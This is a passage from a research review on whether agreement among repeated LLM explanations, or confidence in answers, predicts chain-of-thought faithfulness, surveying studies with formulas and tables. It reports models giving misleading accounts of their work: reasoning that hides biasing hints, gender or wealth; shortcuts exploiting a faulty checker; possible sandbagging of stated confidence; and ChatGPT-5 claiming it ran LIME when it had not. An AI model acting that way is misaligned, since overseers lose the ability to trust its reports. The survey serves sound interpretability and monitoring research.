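Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) were the first to compare agreement with faithfulness, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of maths word problems and two of commonsense questions. The models explained their answers either by listing the most important words in the question or by writing a chain of thought. For each question, they collected explanations either for ten paraphrases or from five random samples with the original wording.

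For word lists, agreement is the share of the top $k$ words that keep their place:

$$\mathrm{TR}(L_i,L_0)=\frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|\{w:\ w\text{ has the same rank in the top }k\text{ of }L_i\text{ and }L_0\}\bigr|$$

Here $L_0$ is the original list, $L_i$ is a repeated list and $k$ is 3. If the original list is "peaches, Steven, Jake" and the repeated list is "peaches, Jake, Steven", agreement is 1/3, because only "peaches" is in the same position in both.

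Chains of thought need a looser comparison, since two chains can make the same point in different words. A separate model judges whether one step entails another, giving $E=1$ if it does and 0 otherwise. For chains $a$ and $b$ with $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps,

$$\mathrm{CoTA}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\max_j E(a_i,b_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\max_i E(a_i,b_j)\Bigr)$$

This is the share of steps in either chain that have a counterpart in the other. If two of the three steps in one chain match something in the other, and both steps in the other have a match, agreement is 4/5. For either kind of explanation, confidence is the average agreement between the repeated explanations and the original. (The paper calls this average "uncertainty", although a higher value means more agreement.)

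The stated confidence scores that Tanneru and colleagues collected were nearly constant, averaging 94.46%. In the paper's sample response, the model has to work out how many peaches Steven has, given that Jake has 17, which is 11 fewer than Steven. The model assigns 60% of the importance to "peaches" and 20% to each boy's name, with 100% confidence. It assigns none to "11", "17" or "fewer", which are all needed to reach the answer.

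Tanneru and colleagues found agreement more informative, reporting that explanations with higher agreement tend to be more faithful. They suggest using agreement as a test of faithfulness, but the evidence is too limited to support that.

For chains of thought, they measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short and checking how often the answer stayed the same. This gives one figure per dataset, so the reported link is based on only five points, all from InstructGPT, and one of them doesn't fit the trend. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Differences between datasets could also produce the link, as with the pooled results for stated confidence. Maths problems may need written reasoning more than commonsense questions do, and their steps may vary less from one explanation to the next.

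For word lists, the measures of faithfulness and agreement overlap because both test whether the list is stable under small changes of wording. To measure faithfulness, the team replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the new list contained the synonyms in the same positions. To measure agreement, they paraphrased the question and checked whether the list stayed the same. If a model always listed the first three words of the question, its agreement would be perfect on the paper's examples, where the paraphrases change only the final sentence of a problem. Its measured faithfulness would also be perfect, because the synonyms would appear in the right positions whatever the model had used to find the answer.

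Tanneru and colleagues also conclude that agreement is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. They test this in an appendix for chains of thought on each dataset, using both paraphrasing and sampling. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten differences is significant, and in three of them agreement is higher for incorrect answers. For InstructGPT, four of the ten are significant, all on maths problems. With only 100 questions per dataset, the tests could easily miss a modest difference. In the version published a year later, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) again report higher agreement for correct answers, at three levels of randomness on one maths dataset. But even a firm link between agreement and correctness would not establish a link between agreement and faithfulness, since *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that correctness and faithfulness are only weakly associated.

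### Explanations that are stable and wrong

The second premise, that invented accounts vary, fails when the same influence shapes every explanation. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts with biasing features, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always (A). These features changed models' answers, and the models wrote reasoning that supported the new answers without mentioning the features. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a simplified example. Asked whether 3! is 3 or 6, a model correctly multiplies 1, 2 and 3, but when the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3". Because the suggestion is in the prompt for every sample, it can push every explanation in the same direction.

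Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the biasing feature, in which case it should not be expected to mention it. Even if they are right, the explanation still leaves out what changed the answer.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured this kind of omission over repeated samples. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but none mentioned gender in either version.

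Sampling more explanations would not have revealed the omission. A hundred explanations that don't mention gender are good evidence that GPT-3.5 mentions it less than 3% of the time, but they don't show whether gender affected the model's choice. Only the swap showed that. Paraphrasing wouldn't help either, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps the candidates' genders.

For their main experiments, Matton and colleagues used another model to list the concepts in each question and then edit or remove them one at a time. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question. A concept's causal effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. Their faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's causal effect and how often the explanations cite it, so the score doesn't depend on whether explanations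 agree.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64), but its explanations never cited wealth and always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had almost no effect (0.03). GPT-4o usually answered that the question was too ambiguous to decide, but when the references to wealth were removed, it often picked the man asking for help.

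The published citation rates also allow a rough estimate of agreement. If a share $p$ of explanations cite a concept, the probability that two random explanations both cite it or both omit it is $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The table averages this probability over the three concepts listed for each of two questions. The second question is about the long-term treatment of a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice.

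| Question | Model | Agreement on what to cite | Faithfulness (90% credible interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bake sale | GPT-4o | 1.00 | −0.34 (−0.92 to 0.28) |
| Bake sale | GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.72 (0.17 to 1.00) |
| Bake sale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.45 (−0.18 to 1.00) |
| Treatment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | −0.27 (−0.75 to 0.22) |
| Treatment | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.13 (−0.37 to 0.58) |

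On both questions, the model with the highest agreement had the lowest faithfulness. The intervals are wide, and Matton and colleagues present these questions as examples of unfaithfulness, so the table is weak evidence of how common the pattern is. But it does show that a model's repeated explanations can agree almost perfectly and still cite the wrong things.

The underlying distinction is between random and systematic error. Suppose a cause has true importance $t$ and the $i$-th explanation gives it importance

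$$e_i=t+b+\varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is an error that every explanation shares and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ explanations then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Taking more samples shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Agreement is high when $\sigma$ is small, whatever the size of $b$. In the nurse example, every explanation gives gender no importance, so the explanations agree perfectly on gender and $\sigma$ is zero. But $b$ equals $-t$, so the error is as large as gender's true importance.

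Both kinds of error probably matter in practice. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, sampled five explanations for each decision and compared the input words that influenced each explanation with those that influenced the decision. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of commonsense questions, the rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The gap suggests a good deal of random variation, although some of it may be noise in the measure of influence. Even the best explanations matched the decision poorly. With a second measure of influence, the averages were 0.34 and 0.49. They identified the best explanation by its match with the decision, and the most common explanation may not be the best one.

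Agreement is more useful for identifying faithful explanations when errors are random than when they are systematic. Suppose 50 of 100 explanations are faithful, and 90% of the faithful ones have high agreement. If the unfaithful ones contain only random errors and 10% of them have high agreement, then 45 of the 50 high-agreement explanations are faithful. If the errors are systematic and 90% of the unfaithful ones have high agreement, only 45 of the 90 high-agreement explanations are faithful. Selecting for agreement doesn't help in this case, because the proportion of faithful explanations is the same as in the full set.

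### Whether faithfulness tests measure only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests used to judge explanations have a similar weakness. A typical test, like those with planted hints, checks whether an explanation mentions an edit that changed the answer. Such tests compare only the model's outputs, not its internal processes. A model's answers and explanations could therefore match even if different internal processes produced them. For this reason, they call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When they ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results.

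Agreement among explanations is weaker evidence than self-consistency in this sense, because self-consistency at least involves the model's behaviour. GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that gender didn't matter, but its choices changed when the genders were changed.

Later experiments support the distinction. *RFEval* (2026) checked whether models' reasoning supported their answers. In unaltered responses, the consistency score was about 0.99 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Faithfulness scores, measured by altering the reasoning and looking for an effect on the answer, were lower. One reason to expect this gap, according to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), is that a model may produce a coherent chain of reasoning to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

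One of the two main replies to Parcalabescu and Frank accepts that the tests measure consistency and argues that consistency is worth having. Mayne and colleagues argue that people mainly use explanations to learn how a model will behave on similar inputs, which observers can check without looking inside the model. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat chain-of-thought faithfulness as one form of self-consistency and want developers to train for it. They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming unhelpfully cautious, and they cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

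The other response is to examine the model's internal processing. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores an explanation by the share of its concepts that matter to that processing. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find internal concepts that a model uses both in its chain of thought and when answering directly, remove them, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They conclude that matching concepts are not enough without such a causal test.

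Parcalabescu and Frank are right that consistent outputs can't confirm an explanation, but outputs can refute one. If swapping the candidates' genders reverses a model's preference, an explanation that doesn't mention gender is incomplete, regardless of what happens inside the model. The objection therefore weakens Matton and colleagues' results less than it weakens the link that Tanneru and colleagues found for word lists, which may be a correlation between two forms of stability.

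### Agreement against independent measures

Few studies compare agreement, or anything close to it, with a separate measure of faithfulness. The best evidence for a link comes from *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures uncertainty by predictive entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. When entropy is low, repeated samples will mostly agree. The paper counts an answer as less faithful if the reasoning steps it depends on differ from those that should support it, judging by their content. Less faithful answers had higher entropy, as the argument from stability predicts. For intermediate steps, the association became much weaker with distance from the answer and sometimes reversed. Low entropy in the answer may therefore give some indication of how the answer was reached, but it is a poor guide to the earlier reasoning.

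Mehta proposed that majority voting should filter out unfaithful reasoning if it is erratic but reinforce it if it comes from a strong prior belief. He tested four models on 100 maths problems and counted reasoning as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to skip the reasoning. Going from one sample to five raised the faithfulness score from 0.270 to 0.891 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.440 to 0.541 for DeepSeek-v3.2, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-flash. Mehta concluded that the effect depends on the model.

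The jump for Claude is more likely an artefact. Mehta's procedure tests every sampled response, and drawing more responses from the same model shouldn't change the share that pass. Something else probably differed between the two conditions, such as how the software extracted the answers. Reasoning also scores as faithful when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and Claude's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%. These results don't show which prediction is right.

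A study of colour judgements shows more clearly that models can give consistent but inaccurate explanations. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed models line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in. Each model stated how much of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, then named the object's colour. The models stated consistent rules across four ways of prompting for them, but GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a strongly associated colour. In one response it set a threshold of 50%, noted that an apple was "predominantly white" and answered "red".

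GPT-5's stated threshold rose by only about 3 points between an uncoloured object and a fully coloured one. But on drawings of familiar objects with no colour at all, four of the five models, including GPT-5, named a colour in 15–25% of cases, although any threshold above zero rules that out.

The 173 human participants showed nearly the opposite pattern. Those who stated a rule before seeing the drawings gave an average threshold of 60%, and those who stated it afterwards gave 52%. The threshold at which they actually began to name the colour was also lower in the second group, at 26% rather than 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap between the stated and actual thresholds to people's tendency to overestimate how much of an object is coloured.

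An explanation of one answer might behave differently from a stated threshold, which is a general rule. Models with known preferences would allow a more direct test. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers trained models on 5,000 choices generated from random weights, such as how much a buyer cares about each attribute of a product. The weights never appeared in the training data. The models' reports of their weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. Researchers could ask for each report many times and check whether reports with higher agreement were more accurate, much as they can compare an activation oracle's repeated answers with a planted secret.

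The errors in such reports can be systematic. In a replication, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to make the right choices, but their reports had clearly negative faithfulness scores, whereas random guesses would have scored close to zero. Averaging more of these reports would therefore only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preferences.

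## Confidence in the answer and reliance on the written reasoning

When a model assigns a high probability to its answer, its reasoning also seems more trustworthy. Good reasoning leads to right answers and justifies confidence in them, so a chain of thought that ends with 99% confidence in the answer should be better than one that ends with 60%.

High confidence could equally suggest that the reasoning played no part in the answer. A model can name the capital of France without reasoning about it. If asked to reason anyway, it will write a few sentences leading to Paris, but it would have answered Paris whatever it had written.

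The argument for trust is mainly about whether the reasoning is sound, while the argument against it is about *reliance*, which is how much a model's answer changes when someone removes or corrupts its chain of thought. A model can ignore sound reasoning or rely on unsound reasoning. Reliance is only one aspect of faithfulness, but experimenters can measure it directly.

### Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

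Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four such tests. In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to say what share of the whole population has at least four. It writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and picks that option. An experimenter can then edit the reasoning in four ways:

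- **Cut it short.** Keep only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, asking for an answer each time.
- **Insert a mistake.** A second model rewrites one sentence with an error, and the original model continues from there. When "24%" became "20%" in the TV question, the model calculated 6% and chose the option of 4.67%.
- **Replace it with filler.** Swap the text for rows of dots. If the dots improve accuracy, the model must be using the extra processing for work that the written reasoning may not show.
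- **Paraphrase it.** Reword the text but keep its meaning. If accuracy falls, the model may have hidden information in the exact wording.

A changed answer in the first two tests is evidence that the model relies on its written reasoning, but in the paraphrase test it would be a warning sign. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden work, because dots did not improve accuracy and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original.

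The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 chains of thought for each question. The reliance scores below summarise how often the model's answer changed, across all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance (cut short) | Reliance (mistake) |
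| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
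| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The better the model did on a task without reasoning, the less it generally relied on reasoning, although the three tasks in the middle (TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag) don't follow this order. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may depend more on its chain of thought when it can't do the task without one. They also found that, on most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning than smaller ones did. Both results fit the Paris argument, but they concern accuracy on whole tasks rather than confidence in single answers.

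A model can rely heavily on its reasoning and gain little accuracy from it. In LogiQA, where reliance was high, reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, and in HellaSwag the model did worse with reasoning than without. An explanation can also be accurate when reliance is low because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, a model can settle on an answer first and still describe its reasons correctly afterwards.

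### Reliance in eight languages

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a more precise version of the Paris argument, that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer. They used professional translations of one exam to vary what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Models see far less Yoruba than English during training, so they should recall fewer facts in Yoruba.

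The team gave 1,347 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The questions were in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Four of their subjects mostly require knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts), and four require reasoning (formal logic and three kinds of mathematics).

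Resck and colleagues measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer, which can register an effect even when the answer stays the same. Let $z$ be that probability with the original reasoning and $z'$ the probability after an edit. Then

$$\Delta p=z-z',\qquad \Delta\log p=\log z-\log z'$$

If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.33, $\Delta p$ is 0.66 and $\Delta\log p$ is 1.10. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.10, $\Delta p$ is 0.20, but $\Delta\log p$ is still 1.10, because in both cases the probability falls to a third of its starting value. The team mainly used $\Delta\log p$, since models start from lower probabilities in languages they know less well. A third measure is whether a different answer has become the most probable.

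Resck and colleagues edited the reasoning somewhat differently from Lanham and colleagues. They kept only the first third of it, replaced every character with a dot, swapped one word for its antonym, or paraphrased the first three quarters and let the model finish. The paraphrases altered the text a good deal and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the antonyms did. Resck and colleagues therefore treat paraphrasing as another way to corrupt the reasoning, not as a test for hidden information.

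On knowledge questions, changing one word of the model's written reasoning lowered the answer's probability in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. These figures count any drop in $\log p$ above 0.01, or about 1% of the original probability, and most of the answers stayed the same. In world religions, where the trend was steepest, the edit changed 2% of answers in English and about 10% in Yoruba. Models relied on their reasoning for more answers in lower-resource languages, but when the edit had an effect, it was not significantly larger in those languages.

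Reasoning questions showed much less of this pattern, as expected if a model has to work out the answer in any language. Resck and colleagues compared questions that the same model had answered in both English and Yoruba. On knowledge questions, the one-word edit changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40. The difference between the two kinds of question was in the same direction for all four models and all four edits, although it was small for Qwen. The results from cutting the reasoning short fitted the hypothesis least well, because on knowledge questions models did not rely on their written reasoning significantly more in lower-resource languages.

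The Yoruba results come from an unusual subset of responses. The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. This figure is unrelated to the 35% of answers that the edit affected. Aya produced usable responses to 4% of the Yoruba questions and Llama to 13%. Among the usable Yoruba responses, 31% of the answers were right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

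The model that made the edits was also unreliable, and changed a single word as instructed in only 49% to 67% of cases, depending on the language. When Resck and colleagues kept only the single-word edits, or left out Aya and Llama, the contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in reliance on knowledge questions held up in both checks. The dot test, which doesn't need a second model, gave the most robust contrast.

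They also acknowledge other limits. Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the variation in the amount of training text across languages, and the effect of a language's resources is hard to separate from the effects of its script and family. The questions are largely Western in content, and the reasoning subjects are mostly mathematical. Larger models with long reasoning traces might behave differently.

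Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring chains of thought may be most informative in lower-resource languages. The reasoning affects more answers in those languages, but an overseer would often be monitoring a model that is close to guessing.

### Why the trend disappears within a language

On knowledge questions with a one-word edit, models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Across the eight languages, the correlation between average confidence and average reliance was −0.97. Within a single language, the correlation across individual answers was −0.01, so a less confident answer in Swahili, for example, depended no more on its reasoning than other Swahili answers did.

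This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data vanishes or reverses within each group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two languages.

| | Confident answers | Of these, rely on reasoning | Unsure answers | Of these, rely on reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language A | 90 | 9 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Language B | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
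| Both together | 130 | 25 (19%) | 70 | 25 (36%) |

Within each language, confidence makes no difference to how often answers rely on the written reasoning. In the combined row, unsure answers are almost twice as likely as confident ones to rely on it, but only because 60 of the 70 unsure answers are in language B, where the model relies on its reasoning more often.

A confidence threshold would therefore mislead an overseer who wants to read only the reasoning that the answers rely on. Keeping only the unsure answers raises the share that rely on reasoning from 25% of all 200 answers to 36%, but the answers kept are mostly in language B, and the overseer could have done better by selecting on language alone. The threshold would not help someone who works only in English. Pooling can also hide a relationship. In Jeripity Venkata's results for Claude, the correlation between confidence and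 decision was near zero overall because it reversed between conditions.

The correlation of −0.97 is the most striking of many. Across all 216 combinations of edits, measures and types of question, the average absolute correlation between languages was 0.47. With only eight points, two unrelated quantities would typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.31. The average within languages was 0.06.

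The lack of a trend within languages is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the four models' confidence varied too little to separate answers well. In English, 93% of answers had a probability above 0.99, and even in Yoruba 63% did. A model with more varied confidence might show a trend.

Resck and colleagues conclude that confidence partly explains why reliance rises in lower-resource languages. Including the average probability of the answer in their analysis removed 87% of the trend for one-word edits on knowledge questions. But when they adjusted for confidence in each individual answer, the trend barely shrank, from −0.16 to −0.14 for each tenfold increase in training text. If confidence in an answer determined reliance on the reasoning, this adjustment should have removed most of the trend. Average confidence probably reflects something else about the language, such as how many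 facts the model can recall in it.

### Confidence before the reasoning begins

The Paris argument is about a model's confidence at the start of its reasoning, but all of these confidence figures come from the end, when even a model that started with no idea may be sure.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured how a model's confidence in its answer develops as it reasons. They cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked the model for an answer several times at each point. Confidence was the share of these answers that matched the final one. If confidence rose steadily, the reasoning had probably helped produce the answer, but if it was high from the start, the model had probably already settled on the answer.

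A separate model, o3-mini, then checked the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models for logical flaws. On commonsense questions, chains with early confidence had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for chains in which confidence grew. The differences were proportionally smaller on the other three sets of questions. In graduate-level science, for example, the averages were 2.78 and 2.50. Wrong answers don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared among correct commonsense answers. With a slightly different cut-off between the groups, 12.5% of those chains with early confidence had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

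In the most common kind of logical flaw, the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it. This is close to an unfaithful explanation, though not the same thing. One question asked which idea a man called James might not like. The model wrote that he would probably favour option D, then answered A. Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but it is not a clear one, because favouring D is a reason to rule D out. When the model was asked to answer early, it chose A at least 92% of the time from the first part of the reasoning onwards.

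Early confidence can also be a sign that a model is using a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created three kinds of shortcut for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number. In another, they trained a model on questions whose index number was the answer. In the third, they trained it with a faulty checker that accepted any number divisible by 5. They counted a response as a shortcut if its answer was acceptable only because of the hint or the faulty checker.

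They estimated confidence after each step of the reasoning and summarised it over the whole chain. The table gives the AUROC for detecting shortcuts in Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics. An AUROC above 0.5 means that shortcut responses had *higher* confidence during the reasoning.

| Kind of confidence | Professor's hint | Answer in the index number | Faulty checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
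| How concentrated the answer probabilities are | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Stated number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Probability of saying the answer would pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |

The first two rows show that confidence, measured early enough, can be evidence against the written reasoning. The signal was weaker on questions about computer code, where agreement scored between 0.623 and 0.743. Still, the method based on answer probabilities did better in every setting than GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and looked for shortcuts.

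The models' reports of their own confidence were unreliable, and several models reported lower confidence when they used shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, or deliberately understating confidence. For the hints, an innocent explanation is at least as likely. The shortcut responses are, by definition, on questions that the model gets wrong without help, so a model that judged its ability accurately would report lower confidence on them.

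*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* associates unfaithful answers with *low* confidence. Across its models and datasets, the rank correlation between uncertainty about the final answer and the unfaithfulness of that answer was between 0.33 and 0.80. This is compatible with the results above, despite the apparent conflict, because the findings concern confidence at different moments. A model that works out an answer should have low confidence at the start and high confidence at the end, while a model that takes a shortcut may have high confidence throughout, so final confidence alone can't distinguish the two.

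Confidence in the answer is also a weak predictor of whether the rest of the reasoning is faithful. For the largest model in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, uncertainty about the answer had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.15 with the unfaithfulness of the whole chain.

### Reasoning that drives the answer but omits the cause

A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought even if the chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint suggests that a patient has measles. The model never mentions the hint, but it describes an ambiguous rash as typical of measles and then reaches that diagnosis. Changing the description of the rash would change the diagnosis, so the answer relies heavily on the written reasoning. But a reader could not tell why the model described the rash that way.

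Tests with planted hints measure this second property, disclosure. The reasoning passes if it mentions a hint that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues used such tests in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied them to reasoning models in 2025.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the chains failed for every dataset and hint. When they replaced the failed chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. These models were relying on reasoning that left out the hint. They also traced part of the hint's influence through the reasoning itself, as in the measles case.

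They argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list every influence on an answer. To test this, they sampled 128 responses to each question. If $n$ responses follow the hint and $c$ of them mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions it is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses for Gemma-3-4B when the hint came from a professor. Sampling more responses made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares.

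The argument is right about what an omission proves, but it should do little to reassure an overseer. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one in 16 did so would be 89%. But people usually read only one explanation, and it would leave out the hint 87% of the time. That explanation would lack information the overseer needs, whether one calls it incomplete or unfaithful.

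Disclosure varies greatly between models, as Young found, and also with the type of hint. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints that appealed to authority 40.9% of the time and hints that invited them to please the user 45.5% of the time. They acknowledged 71.8% of the authority hints but only 43.6% of the hints to please the user. The acknowledgment rates include hints that the models mentioned but did not follow. Models can therefore disclose one influence much more often than another of similar strength.

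No study appears to have directly tested whether a model's confidence predicts disclosure. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* includes "confidence" among its seven categories, but the term refers to confident wording in the hint. The closest result is from Gai and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to build confidence gradually, by penalising reasoning chains in which it could already give the right answer early on. When given problems with misleading hints, the model acknowledged the hint in 22.2% of responses on competition problems, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training, and in 8.2% on a set of hard arithmetic problems, compared with 5.4%.

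This result is consistent with early confidence making a model less likely to disclose the hint, but the training also changed how the model reasoned in other ways. The experiment compares two models, and doesn't show whether a given model discloses the hint more often when it is less confident. Even after the training, the model never acknowledged the hint in more than three quarters of its responses.

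Problem difficulty may also affect the relationship between confidence and disclosure. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged hints most often on two of the harder mathematics datasets. If models are also less confident on hard problems, confidence and disclosure could be negatively correlated across datasets even if they are unrelated within each one.

A direct test would have to avoid that problem by comparing responses to the same kind of question and hint. It should also measure confidence before and after adding the hint. A hint is most likely to change an answer in which the model had low confidence, and may then produce high confidence in the new one. Final confidence could therefore be high because of a hint that the explanation doesn't mention.

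### Correct answers and faithful explanations

Confidence might still predict faithfulness indirectly, if confident answers are more often correct and correct answers have more faithful explanations. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested the second condition. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B made these decisions on ten datasets and scored the importance of each field or word.

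To test the scores, the team removed the 10% of each pair of records scored as most important, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They measured performance at each stage with F1, which combines precision and recall, and used the area under the resulting curve as the faithfulness score. A lower area is better because removing information that mattered should quickly reduce performance.

They then subtracted the area for incorrect decisions from the area for correct ones, so a negative difference means explanations were more faithful when the decision was correct. For Claude, the difference was −0.471 with a plain prompt and −0.480 when it reasoned step by step, but it shrank to −0.090 when the prompt included worked examples. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the difference stayed within 0.05 of zero.

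The large difference in Claude's faithfulness scores between correct and incorrect decisions may be partly an artefact. The paper describes F1 as a measure of prediction performance, which suggests a comparison with the true labels, but it doesn't explain how this works for a group containing only wrong decisions. F1 would start at zero for that group. Removing a field that had misled Claude could correct the decision and raise F1, so a faithful explanation would get a bad score. However, explanation methods that test many altered versions of the records had far better faithfulness scores overall, and these scores barely differed between correct and incorrect decisions. If the scoring were reversed for wrong decisions, those methods should have shown a large difference too.

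Other evidence gives little reason to expect a general link. If correctness and the answer's unfaithfulness score were unrelated, an incorrect response would score worse than a randomly chosen correct one in 50% of pairs. For the largest model in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, the incorrect response scored worse in about 44% of pairs on each of two mathematics datasets and 63% on questions that combine several facts.

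Even a modest link between correctness and faithfulness would add very little to the correlation between confidence and faithfulness. If confidence had a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, and correctness had a correlation of 0.2 with faithfulness, this indirect route would contribute only 0.1.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had used LIME, a standard method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, and it supplied the formulas. It had not run LIME, and in several responses it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

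## Scores attached to labels of features inside a model

The score on a feature label comes from a test that someone ran, whereas ChatGPT-5 made up the method behind its importance scores. A label's score should therefore be better evidence of accuracy than a number a model writes about its own explanation, but the usual tests check only part of what people take a label to mean.

### How a label gets its score

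*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of scoring a label by how well it predicts activity. In that paper, GPT-4 labelled the neurons, or single units, of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label from excerpts on which the neuron was active, then used the label to predict the neuron's activity on each token of new excerpts.

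The *simulation score* is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity. If $a_t$ is the real activity on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the prediction,

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

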